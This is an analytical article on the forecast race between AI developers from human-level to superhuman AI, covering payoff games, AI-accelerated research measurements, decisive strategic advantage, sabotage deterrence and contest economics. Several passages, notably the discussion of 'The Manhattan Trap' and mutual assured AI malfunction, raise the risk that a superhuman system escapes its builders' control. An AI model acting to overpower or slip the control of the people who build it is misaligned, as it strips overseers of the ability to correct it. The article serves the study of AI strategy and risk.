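# The race from human-level to superhuman AI: competitive pressure, compute spending and safety effort

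## The prediction, its terms and where AI stands now

The race from human-level to superhuman AI is a predicted contest between AI developers that would begin once one of them has a system that does most intellectual work about as well as skilled people. According to the forecast, rivals who believe a still more capable system would give its owner a commanding position will spend very large sums on computing power to build it first, and will cut safety work to save time. Writers on AI strategy have discussed versions of this forecast since about 2009. Nobody has yet observed such a race from start to finish, so the evidence is indirect.

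The forecast depends on five premises, each building on the ones before:

1. A human-level AI system exists.
2. Superhuman AI can follow from it soon.
3. Whoever gets there first gains a very large advantage, or the people who decide what to spend believe so.
4. Rivals therefore spend up to a large part of that advantage's value to be first.
5. Safety effort costs time, so developers in a hurry cut it.

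An argument like this is less likely to hold than its individual premises suggest. Someone who gives each of the five premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument only about 33%. But belief in the advantage is enough to drive developers' spending, even if that belief is wrong.

Tests of current systems and measurements of research inside AI companies provide evidence about whether human-level AI exists and how soon superhuman AI could follow. Claims about the advantage of being first rest almost entirely on argument. Economic models of contests and developers' payments for chips and data centres are relevant to spending, while game theory and developers' own conduct are relevant to safety effort. Simulated races, expert surveys and the history of arms races provide evidence about both spending and safety, but it is indirect because it comes from games,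 opinions or other technologies rather than the real race.

### The terms

Human-level AI here means AI that does most intellectual work, including AI research, about as well as skilled people. Many authors call this artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Superhuman AI, or superintelligence, clearly outperforms the best human experts in nearly every field. Neither has a universally agreed threshold, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI systems.

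The takeoff period is the time between the first human-level system and the first superhuman one. Its length matters mainly relative to the gap between rivals. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports an estimate by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that only a few months often separate the leading US companies and that Chinese models generally trail American ones by six to twelve months. With gaps of that size, a takeoff of several years would leave many developers in contention, while one of a few weeks could be over before the second company had a human-level system.

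### Racing as a game

Two hypothetical developers, A and B, each choose whether to race or hold back without knowing what the other will do. In each cell of the table, the first number is what A gets and the second is what B gets, in arbitrary units.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, x |
| **A races** | x, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose x, the payoff from racing while the other side holds back, is 4. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A in both cases, and likewise for B, so both race and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Its only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices in which no player gains by changing only its own choice, is for both to race.

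Now suppose x is 2, perhaps because a system built in a hurry has a real chance of harming its own maker. A then does better by holding back if B holds back (3 against 2), but still does better by racing if B races (1 against 0). This is a coordination game with two Nash equilibria, one where both hold back and one where both race. A's best choice depends on the probability p that B will hold back. Holding back gives A an average of 3p, and racing gives 2p + (1 − p), so A should hold back if p is above one half. For any x between 1 and 3, the threshold is 1/(4 − x). At x = 2.5, A has to be two-thirds sure that B will hold back, and as x gets close to 3, A has to be almost certain.

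In the prisoner's dilemma, a believable promise from B not to race won't keep A from racing, because A gains by racing even if B keeps its word. Something has to change the payoffs, such as a penalty for racing. In the coordination game, good information about B can be enough to keep A from racing. Formal models of AI races differ on which game developers are in, and the answer depends largely on how much of the danger from racing falls on the racer itself.

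Amodei (2026) expresses both worries in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls a commercial race to the bottom "very real", and he rejects a stop to AI development partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, which is the fear of getting the 0 in the table. He still wants governments and industry to slow the pace together. That would make sense in either game, though in a prisoner's dilemma it would need enforcement.

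### What changes at the human-level milestone

Before human-level AI, a developer that wants faster progress can buy chips to run more experiments, but it also has to hire people to design and interpret those experiments, and good researchers are scarce. A human-level system can, by definition, do AI research. Its owner can run more copies of it on more chips, so spending on compute then adds research labour as well as experiments.

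A simple model in Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how much this could matter. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. She treats AI capability as training compute multiplied by "compute multipliers", which are algorithmic improvements that produce more capability from the same compute. Finding those improvements takes labour and experiment compute. If the two matter equally, the speed of discovery is proportional to √(labour × experiment compute).

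With a fixed research staff, doubling experiment compute then makes discovery √2, or about 1.4, times as fast. If compute also supplies the labour, doubling it doubles both labour and experiment compute, and discovery goes twice as fast. But chips running AI researchers cannot run experiments at the same time, so the developer has to divide them between the two. Ideas also get harder to find, as Cotra stresses, so holding a faster pace takes more and more labour.

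Cotra works backwards from the assumption that AI has roughly doubled overall progress at Anthropic. She reckons that algorithmic progress would then be about 2 to 3 times as fast, which would take 4 to 9 times the labour. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find, she guesses that it would take about 10 times the labour. Anthropic employees who use its most capable internal model estimate their own productivity gain at about 12 times on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The match is weaker support than it looks, because the employees' number comes from informal Slack polls and interviews, and Cotra's depends heavily on the equal weights. If labour counted for a third of the result instead of half, the same algorithmic progress would take 8 to 27 times the labour instead of 4 to 9.

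Developers already buy some research labour this way by using AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at list prices, up 62% in a month. The heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth a day. OpenAI also asked researchers how much of their team's compute they would give up to keep the agents for three months and, separately, how much of its headcount. The median answers were 30% of compute and 40% of headcount.

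### Whether anyone has passed the milestone

In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. No generally accepted test exists. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that requires systems to work out the goals of unfamiliar interactive environments, Astra scored 62.7% with standard software around the model and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize, which makes the benchmark, cautions that even a near-perfect score on a benchmark would not prove AGI.

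Elon Musk announced on 22 November that superintelligence was here. Two days earlier, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem from 1859, which he worked out with the company's model Claude. Musk's post named no model and offered no evidence, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no AI system can yet drive a car in all conditions, which most teenagers learn to do in about 20 hours. Neither the proof nor LeCun's reply settles much. A great proof is superhuman work in one field, while superintelligence is defined as superhuman ability in nearly every field. LeCun's examples concern driving and robotics, but human-level AI as defined here is about intellectual work.

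AI research is the more useful test, since the race depends on it. In the September instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI claimed to have reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But in the November figures, agents failed at most tasks that would take a person two to eight hours: they completed 46% of those taking two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those taking four to eight, up from 13%. They succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor training runs but at only 25% of those to write code for running and serving models.

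OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, which would affect the trend, according to the Russian site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Staff working on safety and on the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas behind OpenAI's recent models. Some staff working on the first stage said they developed ideas jointly with the company's coding agent.

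Anthropic instead measures the share of its AI research that Claude "leads", which it put at 26% for August 2026. Yet Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic does not consider Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, close to replacing all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Naam argues more broadly in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks overstate what AI systems can do. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, he finds that agents manage far shorter tasks in real work than popular forecasts imply, and that the gap widened at OpenAI between June and October.

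On the public evidence, no developer had a human-level system by the end of November 2026. The results are uneven, which suggests there may be no clear day on which one arrives. A system could prove famous theorems while still needing people to choose its research problems, and rivals could start racing with quite different beliefs about how far each has got.

### Whether AI already speeds up AI research

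How soon superhuman AI could follow human-level AI depends partly on whether AI speeds up its own development. In September, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of progress due to AI, but on 10 November, in a filing for its stock-market listing, it declared that it had met the doubling threshold in its safety policy. To meet that threshold, Anthropic must observe or expect two years of ordinary progress in one year, and automated research must plausibly be responsible for a substantial part of the gain. According to Zinner's account, Anthropic relied on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, so the declaration is partly a forecast.

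The best outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, its researchers examined benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

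*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. The result also depends heavily on unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with released models alone, one could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace. OpenAI's figures also suggest a milder acceleration. iXBT gives a rate of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of a general capability index, against the 14 points a year since late 2024 estimated by Epoch AI, the research group that created the index. OpenAI's rate is about 17% faster, though the periods and versions of the index differ.

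Outsiders cannot resolve this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions partly by saying that the details could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. The date of any doubling is also uncertain. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

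Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. In the *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues wrote that progress to 2030 could plausibly plateau, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. METR's work makes acceleration look more likely than it did then. But a short takeoff requires the speed-up to keep growing, and a single year of roughly doubled progress at one company does not show that it will.

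### From Good to Bostrom

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for a short takeoff in "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965). He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design still better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". His argument does not depend on competition between developers. He hoped such a machine would be built soon, provided that it was docile enough for people to keep it under control.

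Later writers added competition to the prediction. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, argued in "The Coming Technological Singularity" (1993) that advances in automation were so advantageous that banning them would only ensure that someone else got them first. Carl Shulman's conference paper "Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions" (2009) treated an intelligence explosion as an arms-control problem. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Shulman wrote "Racing to the Precipice", an early formal model of teams that trade safety for speed. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) combined these ideas and popularised the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals.

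## Arguments that the first superhuman AI would give a decisive advantage

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as one large enough for "complete world domination", as quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). A leader could have this advantage and choose not to use it. It is far greater than the profitable head start that a new product often gives a company.

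Nick Bostrom's argument depends on the "crossover", the point after which an AI system contributes more to its own improvement than people do. He expected progress to speed up sharply from there, so a project with a small lead at the crossover could finish its takeoff before the next project had started. According to a blog summary of his fifth chapter, *Superintelligence* (2020), a lead of months might be long enough for the front-runner to stop its competitors and establish a "singleton", a world with a single power in charge.

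Being far ahead in AI is different from being able to dominate others. Later writers have tried to explain how the first could lead to the second, through faster research, faster economic growth or better weapons.

### How months of lead become years of progress

Suppose one developer builds a human-level system six months before its nearest rival, and the system makes the developer's research ten times as fast. In those six months, the developer makes as much progress as it would otherwise have made in five years. When the rival builds its own human-level system, it is behind by five years of research at the original pace.

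If the follower then gets the same tenfold speed-up and neither learns anything from the other, the gap stops growing, but the follower stays six months behind on the calendar and five years behind in ordinary progress. If ideas later get harder to find, the gap in progress shrinks, although the six months remain. Copying shortens the calendar gap. A follower that steals the leader's system after one month is only ten months of ordinary progress behind.

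The speed-up matters as much as the length of the lead. If AI made progress 1.9 times as fast, as METR estimated for Anthropic, a six-month lead would be worth slightly less than one year of ordinary progress. A tenfold speed-up could be hard to reach because experiments need compute. In Cotra's model, labour counts for half of the result, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute for experiments needs 100 times the labour to go ten times as fast. If labour counted for a third, the developer would need 1,000 times the labour. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, accepts in "II. From AGI to Superintelligence", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that limited compute for experiments is a plausible bottleneck, but he doubts that it or any other would be enough to "definitively slow things down". He expects billions of automated researchers, which would be plenty of labour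 under Cotra's formula, but they would compete with the experiments for chips.

### Kokotajlo's argument about gradual takeoff, and his correction

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that the first superhuman AI could give a decisive advantage even without a sudden takeoff. He noted that the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, after iron-hulled steamships arrived, and judged that several times in the last 300 years one country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. If AI makes change 10 to 100 times as fast as it was in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should give as much advantage as a 30-year lead would have given then. Leads of that length are common in technology. Kokotajlo gave at least a 30% chance that, in such a future, a single AI project would gain the ability to take over.

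Kokotajlo also had to explain how one project could stay ahead when the rest of the world combined makes more discoveries. In his model, each project chooses which discoveries to publish and which to keep secret, and it builds on its own secrets plus everything public. The project with the most secrets makes the fastest progress, so its lead in ideas keeps growing. He expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research would.

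In his January 2021 *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Daniel Kokotajlo explains that his original argument was mistaken because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader holds three years' worth of secrets when everyone's research becomes ten times as fast. Rivals can then rediscover those secrets in less than four months, and the leader would need ten times as many secrets to stay three years ahead. So when most progress is public, faster progress automatically shortens leads.

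The leader does so well in the six-month example only because its own AI supplies the speed-up and nobody else has it yet. If everyone gets the speed-up at once, through published research or AI that anyone can buy, a follower needs about 18 days to make up six months' worth of secrets. Real cases would fall somewhere in between, depending on how much of a company's progress stays inside the company. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage.

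### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In the Forethought essay, Tom Davidson describes how a country could become dominant without threatening anyone. If two countries grow at the same exponential rate, the ratio between their outputs stays constant. But AI that can do both intellectual and physical work would let a country turn output into more labour, which would produce more output, so its growth rate would rise with its size. Davidson illustrates this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is initial output, t is time and k is a constant.

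If k = 0.05, with time in years, and one country starts with an output of 2 and another with 1, they at first grow at 10% and 5% a year. After eight years their outputs are 10 and 1.7, and after nine they are 20 and 1.8, so a lead of two to one has become eleven to one. The equation gives the first country infinite output after ten years, so it can describe only a phase of growth before physical limits take hold.

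Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade with each other grow more like one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can pull away from the rest. Davidson finds it plausible that the leader in AI would reach that share. He estimates that a rise like Britain's in the Industrial Revolution would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

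No country can make advanced chips alone, so leaving the trading system would be expensive. Davidson imagines a break in trade that cuts every country's output to a third. A country that produced more than half of world output before the break would still do so afterwards, and if economies were doubling every year, it would soon recover the lost output.

Davidson finds it a much better objection that other countries could copy the technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad. Their systems might teach German workers to build robots in German factories. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that made its own companies richer. He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a determined, well-coordinated effort to stop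 technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is a bloc of the United States and its allies that extends today's export controls on AI chips to hold back authoritarian countries.

Outgrowing the rest of the world would be harder for a single company. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital, such as machines and buildings. A company that acquired $1 trillion of it and had nine months before rivals caught up would need to double its stock every month to exceed that total, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson would bet against this happening immediately after human-level AI, when he expects doublings to take about a year. He later added that it looks more plausible with the stronger systems that would follow a rapid software takeoff. At least at first, a company's advantage would probably have to come from something other than ordinary growth.

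In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) simulated 20 years of competition between two economies. His model tracks the gaps between them in technology, AI use and hardware. The leader began with a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. In economies where capital adjusts quickly, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's in 46% of runs with a three-month head start and in 62% with a 24-month one. The gap closed in about a fifth of runs, however long the head start.

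Sytsma drew his parameters evenly from wide ranges, so those percentages are not the odds of each outcome. The result depends largely on one parameter, which measures how the technology gap affects its own growth. A negative value means that copying shrinks the gap, and a positive value means that the gap widens itself. The range runs from −0.30 to 0.50, so the parameter is positive in 62.5% of the draws. It was positive in 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold difference.

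The upper end of the range comes from multiplying four estimates. AI software now improves at a logarithmic rate of about 1.4 a year, which means it doubles every six months. Sytsma supposes that automated research makes this four times as fast, that half of software progress matters for overall quality, and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed survives as a lasting gap after copying. That gives 0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4, or about 0.5. He chose the quarter for simplicity, and Kokotajlo's first argument failed because the same quantity is unknown. In the simulations, a longer head start barely changes the share of runs in which the gap closes, so it plausibly makes dominance more extreme without making it much harder to avoid.

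### Winning a war

In Situational Awareness (2024), Aschenbrenner argues that the advantage would be military. A state with superintelligence could put billions of automated scientists and engineers to work on weapons. He expects them to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, which would make a lead of one to three years equivalent to decades of ordinary military progress.

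Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to illustrate the advantage that a lead of decades in military technology can give. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the US-led coalition had no clear advantage in troops, tanks or artillery, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, including guided weapons, early stealth aircraft and better sensors. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

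At ten times the normal pace, a leader would need to be two to three years ahead to build an advantage as large as the coalition's. A six-month lead would be worth five years of normal progress, which is much less. For leads of months, Aschenbrenner instead relies on the possibility that the leader's systems would be so far beyond human ability that hacking, small drone swarms or new biological weapons could disable a rival before the leader had deployed much else.

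He needs that possibility because the Gulf War is evidence about weapons that armies already had and knew how to use. It is weak evidence of how fast a state can turn research into weapons. By the estimates Sytsma uses, chip factories take 2.5 to 6.5 years to build and data centres 1.25 to 5.5, so a six-month lead could be over before one new factory opened. Aschenbrenner answers that robots would build factories much faster, though he concedes that unknown frictions could slow things down. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) lists as one possible outcome of human-level AI that competitors soon catch up and real-world effects come slowly.

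Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. A nuclear power can lose a war and still destroy its enemy's cities, so a decisive advantage over one requires being able to stop nearly all its missiles. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue rivals without upsetting nuclear deterrence, from a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn it. Aschenbrenner expects a strategic monopoly. He argues that better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones would sabotage them, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every opposing missile.

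The political scientist James Fearon disagrees, arguing that countermeasures could defeat such methods and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures (reported in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). The attacker has the harder job, since a few surviving warheads are enough to deter. But nobody can test either view in advance, and a government has reason to worry as soon as it thinks its deterrent might fail.

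### How long leads last

Leads in AI have been short so far. Aschenbrenner notes that OpenAI seemed far ahead when ChatGPT came out in late 2022, but Google was competing seriously about a year and a half later. Davidson gives examples of how easily methods spread. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, it published a graph of how performance improved with computing time, and the announcement made similar systems easier to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek developed its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques.

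Even so, Amodei's estimate of a six- to twelve-month gap between American and Chinese models falls within Kokotajlo's range of 0.3 to 3 years, and the gap of a few months between leading American companies is at about the bottom of that range. Some leads may already be long enough for a decisive advantage, if the leaders can keep them through the takeoff.

Past leads in AI are a poor guide to whether rivals could catch up with the first superhuman AI. People still do most AI research, and they change jobs, talk and publish. Companies also sell access to their best systems, which lets rivals train on the output. Once AI reaches human level, a leader might keep its best systems to itself and use them for research. A commenter on the LessWrong discussion of Davidson's essay, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, argues that leaks and human spies would largely disappear because humans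 would no longer hold the important knowledge. Cyberattacks on a developer deep in a takeoff would also get harder, since its defenders would be superhuman.

But a successful theft would be worth far more once AI reaches human level, because a thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, would get the equivalent of a research staff rather than the useful product a thief would get today. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that security at American companies was so weak that China could easily steal their algorithms and perhaps the finished system, and then race through its own takeoff with less caution. Leaks may therefore become rarer but more damaging, and it is hard to say which effect is larger. Much depends on whether a developer secures its systems before they reach human level, while human researchers and ordinary software still protect them.

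### Sabotage by rivals

Rivals who cannot copy a leader's AI can try to sabotage its computers. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this threat already deters states from attempting a monopoly. They call the situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals have a reason to disable a state's superhuman AI project before it succeeds, because the system would endanger them even if the state kept control of it, and would endanger everyone if the state lost control.

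Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of escalating attacks. A state begins with espionage, then secretly corrupts training data or makes chips fail more often. It can then move to open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, strikes on data centres, and finally threats to targets unrelated to AI. The defender has few good options. Data centres above ground cannot withstand hypersonic missiles. Building them underground would take three to five times as long, push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars and still leave them open to hackers and disloyal staff. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that states will spell out in advance what would provoke an attack, and that the standoff will delay superintelligence while those states work out inspections.

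Whether governments would carry out the threat is much less certain. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, and political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They think an attack becomes more likely if a rival's AI is visibly in an intelligence explosion, but by then it might be too late. Saboteurs have to act after their government recognises the danger and before the rival's AI can protect itself, and a takeoff of weeks might leave them almost no time.

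If MAIM's threat of sabotage is believable, it lowers the value of winning and so reduces the reason to spend. It could also push developers to hide their progress and hurry through the dangerous period. MAIM operates between states. OpenAI and Anthropic cannot threaten to bomb each other's data centres, so it gives them no direct way to restrain each other.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence imply that racing is extremely dangerous for the state that does it. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival.

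If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack before the project was finished. The United States could avoid that risk only if China didn't understand the stakes, didn't find out about the project, or thought it could win the race itself. China would understand the stakes, since states are assumed to be informed. A project this size would be very hard to hide. And if China thinks it can win, an American victory is far from certain.

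Another danger is losing control of the system, since one strong enough to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman add that the advantage would be decisive only if capabilities jumped very quickly, because rivals could keep up with gradual change. They argue that control would also be hardest during such a jump. Even if the system stayed under control, it would give whoever ran it unprecedented power at home, and Katzke and Futerman think a liberal democracy would probably not survive that.

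They conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", in which each prefers mutual restraint to racing and will race only if it expects the other to. In the two-developer table from the previous section, they claim that x is below 3, which makes the game a coordination game. States could then avoid the race with an agreement and a way to check that everyone keeps to it.

The two assumptions aren't enough to support that conclusion. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, but racing alone is worse than mutual restraint only if the combined risks of war, lost control and tyranny outweigh the benefits of winning. Someone who puts those risks at 5% and regards Chinese superintelligence as the end of freedom could accept all their reasoning about rational states and still want to race. Hendrycks and colleagues expect some officials to think this way, and compare them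 with Cold War politicians who said "Better dead than Red". They warn that such officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control. By comparison, the physicist Arthur Compton settled on three in a million as the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere in the first atomic test.

Checking an agreement may also be harder than Katzke and Futerman suggest. They think a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, but Anthropic and OpenAI do their most advanced research inside businesses that sell AI to millions of customers. Inspectors would have to distinguish between uses of very similar chips, perhaps in the same buildings.

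Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, but their argument relies less on states acting rationally and more on confusion. Their "triple risk" is that a racing country could be overtaken, could set off a war, or could, along with everyone else, lose control of AI. Governments can count missiles but not AI capabilities, so each side could expect to win a war and start one. A mistaken fear of a disarming strike could also make leaders quicker to fire in a crisis. Most advanced chips come from Taiwan, where the United States and China already risk a conflict. They advise the United States to work on safety both alone and with others, and to avoid provoking a race that China does not yet appear determined to join.

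### The case for racing anyway

Aschenbrenner's essay, published six months before *The Manhattan Trap*, already contains a reply to it. He agrees that a close race would be terrible for safety, but he doesn't believe that an agreement would hold. He argues that governments that take superintelligence seriously enough to fear it will also understand that falling a few months behind could mean staying behind for good. Either side could break the agreement by starting an intelligence explosion, and each would suspect the other of preparing to do so. He adds that climate treaties, which address what he considers a much easier problem, have not gone well.

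If agreements fail, American restraint only changes who wins the race. Aschenbrenner argues that China could compete by building more power plants and stealing the algorithms. In the decade before he wrote, China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. A dictator with superintelligence could replace soldiers and police with obedient machines and would never again have to fear a coup or an uprising. He therefore wants democracies to build a large lead, which would also give them time for safety work, and then use that lead to impose rules on everyone else, modeled on the nuclear non-proliferation regime.

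This argument is a serious challenge to the assumption that both sides will act reasonably. But if theft is as easy as Aschenbrenner says, an American sprint without much better security would speed up China as well. He also says that whether the lead is two months or two years could decide if there is any room for caution, and Amodei's estimate of six to twelve months falls between the two. Aschenbrenner's plan needs a large, secure lead and his critics' plan needs an agreement that governments can check, but neither exists as of late 2026.

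### Real and believed advantage

Competitors can race to build superhuman AI without being sure it would give them a decisive advantage. A state may doubt that it could rule the world with superintelligence and still fear that a rival would. Each side can also race because it thinks the other expects a decisive advantage.

Some powerful people talk as if they believe the first superhuman AI would give a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues record Donald Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI. The same year Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority", which Katzke and Futerman cite as the kind of language that would alarm Beijing and Moscow.

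Winning can mean things well short of world domination, such as selling more chips or growing faster, and talk of winning doesn't show how much anyone would spend or risk to do it. In late 2024 Katzke and Futerman judged that most American politicians wanted a general technological lead over China, which need not involve a race to superintelligence. Politicians' beliefs could change quickly, though. Aschenbrenner expects governments to take the prize seriously once they see AI automating software engineering, AI companies worth $10 trillion and computing clusters that cost $1 trillion.

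## Economic theory: how much a racing developer would spend

Economists call a competition a contest if every entrant pays for its effort and only the winner gets the prize. A race to superhuman AI fits this description fairly well, because a developer that loses still pays for its chips and electricity. A developer that believes the winner will gain a decisive advantage will think the prize is large, but how much it should spend also depends on how much each extra dollar improves its chance of winning.

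### The marginal rule

Extra spending pays off if the increase in the chance of winning, multiplied by the value of the prize, exceeds the cost. If the prize is worth $10 trillion, to take a round number for illustration, each percentage point is worth $100 billion. A developer should then keep buying compute until the next $100 billion adds less than a point to its chance of winning.

The prize is the difference in value between winning and losing. A company that would be worth $2 trillion as a runner-up and $10 trillion as the winner is competing for $8 trillion. A government that expects the winner to dominate the loser should include the harm of being dominated in the prize, so it may have reason to spend far more than any company.

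It is much harder to estimate how much a faster pace improves a developer's odds of winning. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, assumes that each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.08. In his model, three evenly matched developers each have a one-third chance of winning. A developer one month ahead of the other two has a 35% chance, and one a year ahead has a 55% chance. With a $10 trillion prize, the first month of lead would be worth about $170 billion and the full year about $2.2 trillion.

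Gan chose the 1.08 so that the three developers in his model would put half of their compute into research. He didn't estimate it from data, so it illustrates how the rule works but is not a forecast of what a month is worth.

### Spending as a lottery

Rivals also respond to each other's spending. The standard model is a contest that the economist Gordon Tullock described in 1980, in which each rival's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, as if it were buying lottery tickets. If one developer spends x, all n developers together spend X, and the prize is worth V, that developer's expected profit is (x/X)V − x.

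One more dollar raises its chance of winning by (X − x)/X². By the marginal rule, it stops spending when V(X − x)/X² = 1. If all the rivals are identical, X = nx, and the condition becomes (n − 1)V/(n²x) = 1. Each rival therefore spends (n − 1)V/n², and together they spend (n − 1)V/n. With a prize of $10 trillion, this gives the following totals for the whole race:

| Rivals | Each spends | Together they spend | Expected profit of each |
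|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2.5 trillion | $5.0 trillion | $2.5 trillion |
| 3 | $2.2 trillion | $6.7 trillion | $1.1 trillion |
| 5 | $1.6 trillion | $8.0 trillion | $0.4 trillion |
| 10 | $0.9 trillion | $9.0 trillion | $0.1 trillion |

As more rivals join, each developer spends less, but their total spending rises toward the value of the prize. Most of this spending only offsets what rivals spend. If three developers each spent a tenth as much, each would still have a one-third chance of winning and would save $2 trillion.

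Corchón's *The theory of contests* also works out how many rivals would enter. Companies keep joining until each company's expected profit, V/n², falls to what it could earn elsewhere. If that were $400 billion, five would enter.

In the lottery, a developer that doubles its spending gets twice as many tickets. In the more general version in Corchón's survey, the number of tickets is spending raised to a power ε. When ε is at most 1, n developers competing for a prize worth V spend a total of ε(n − 1)V/n. In Gan's model, and in Cotra's when the research staff is fixed, research speed grows with the square root of compute. If a developer's tickets are proportional to its research speed, ε is one half, and three rivals together spend $3.3 trillion instead of $6.7 trillion.

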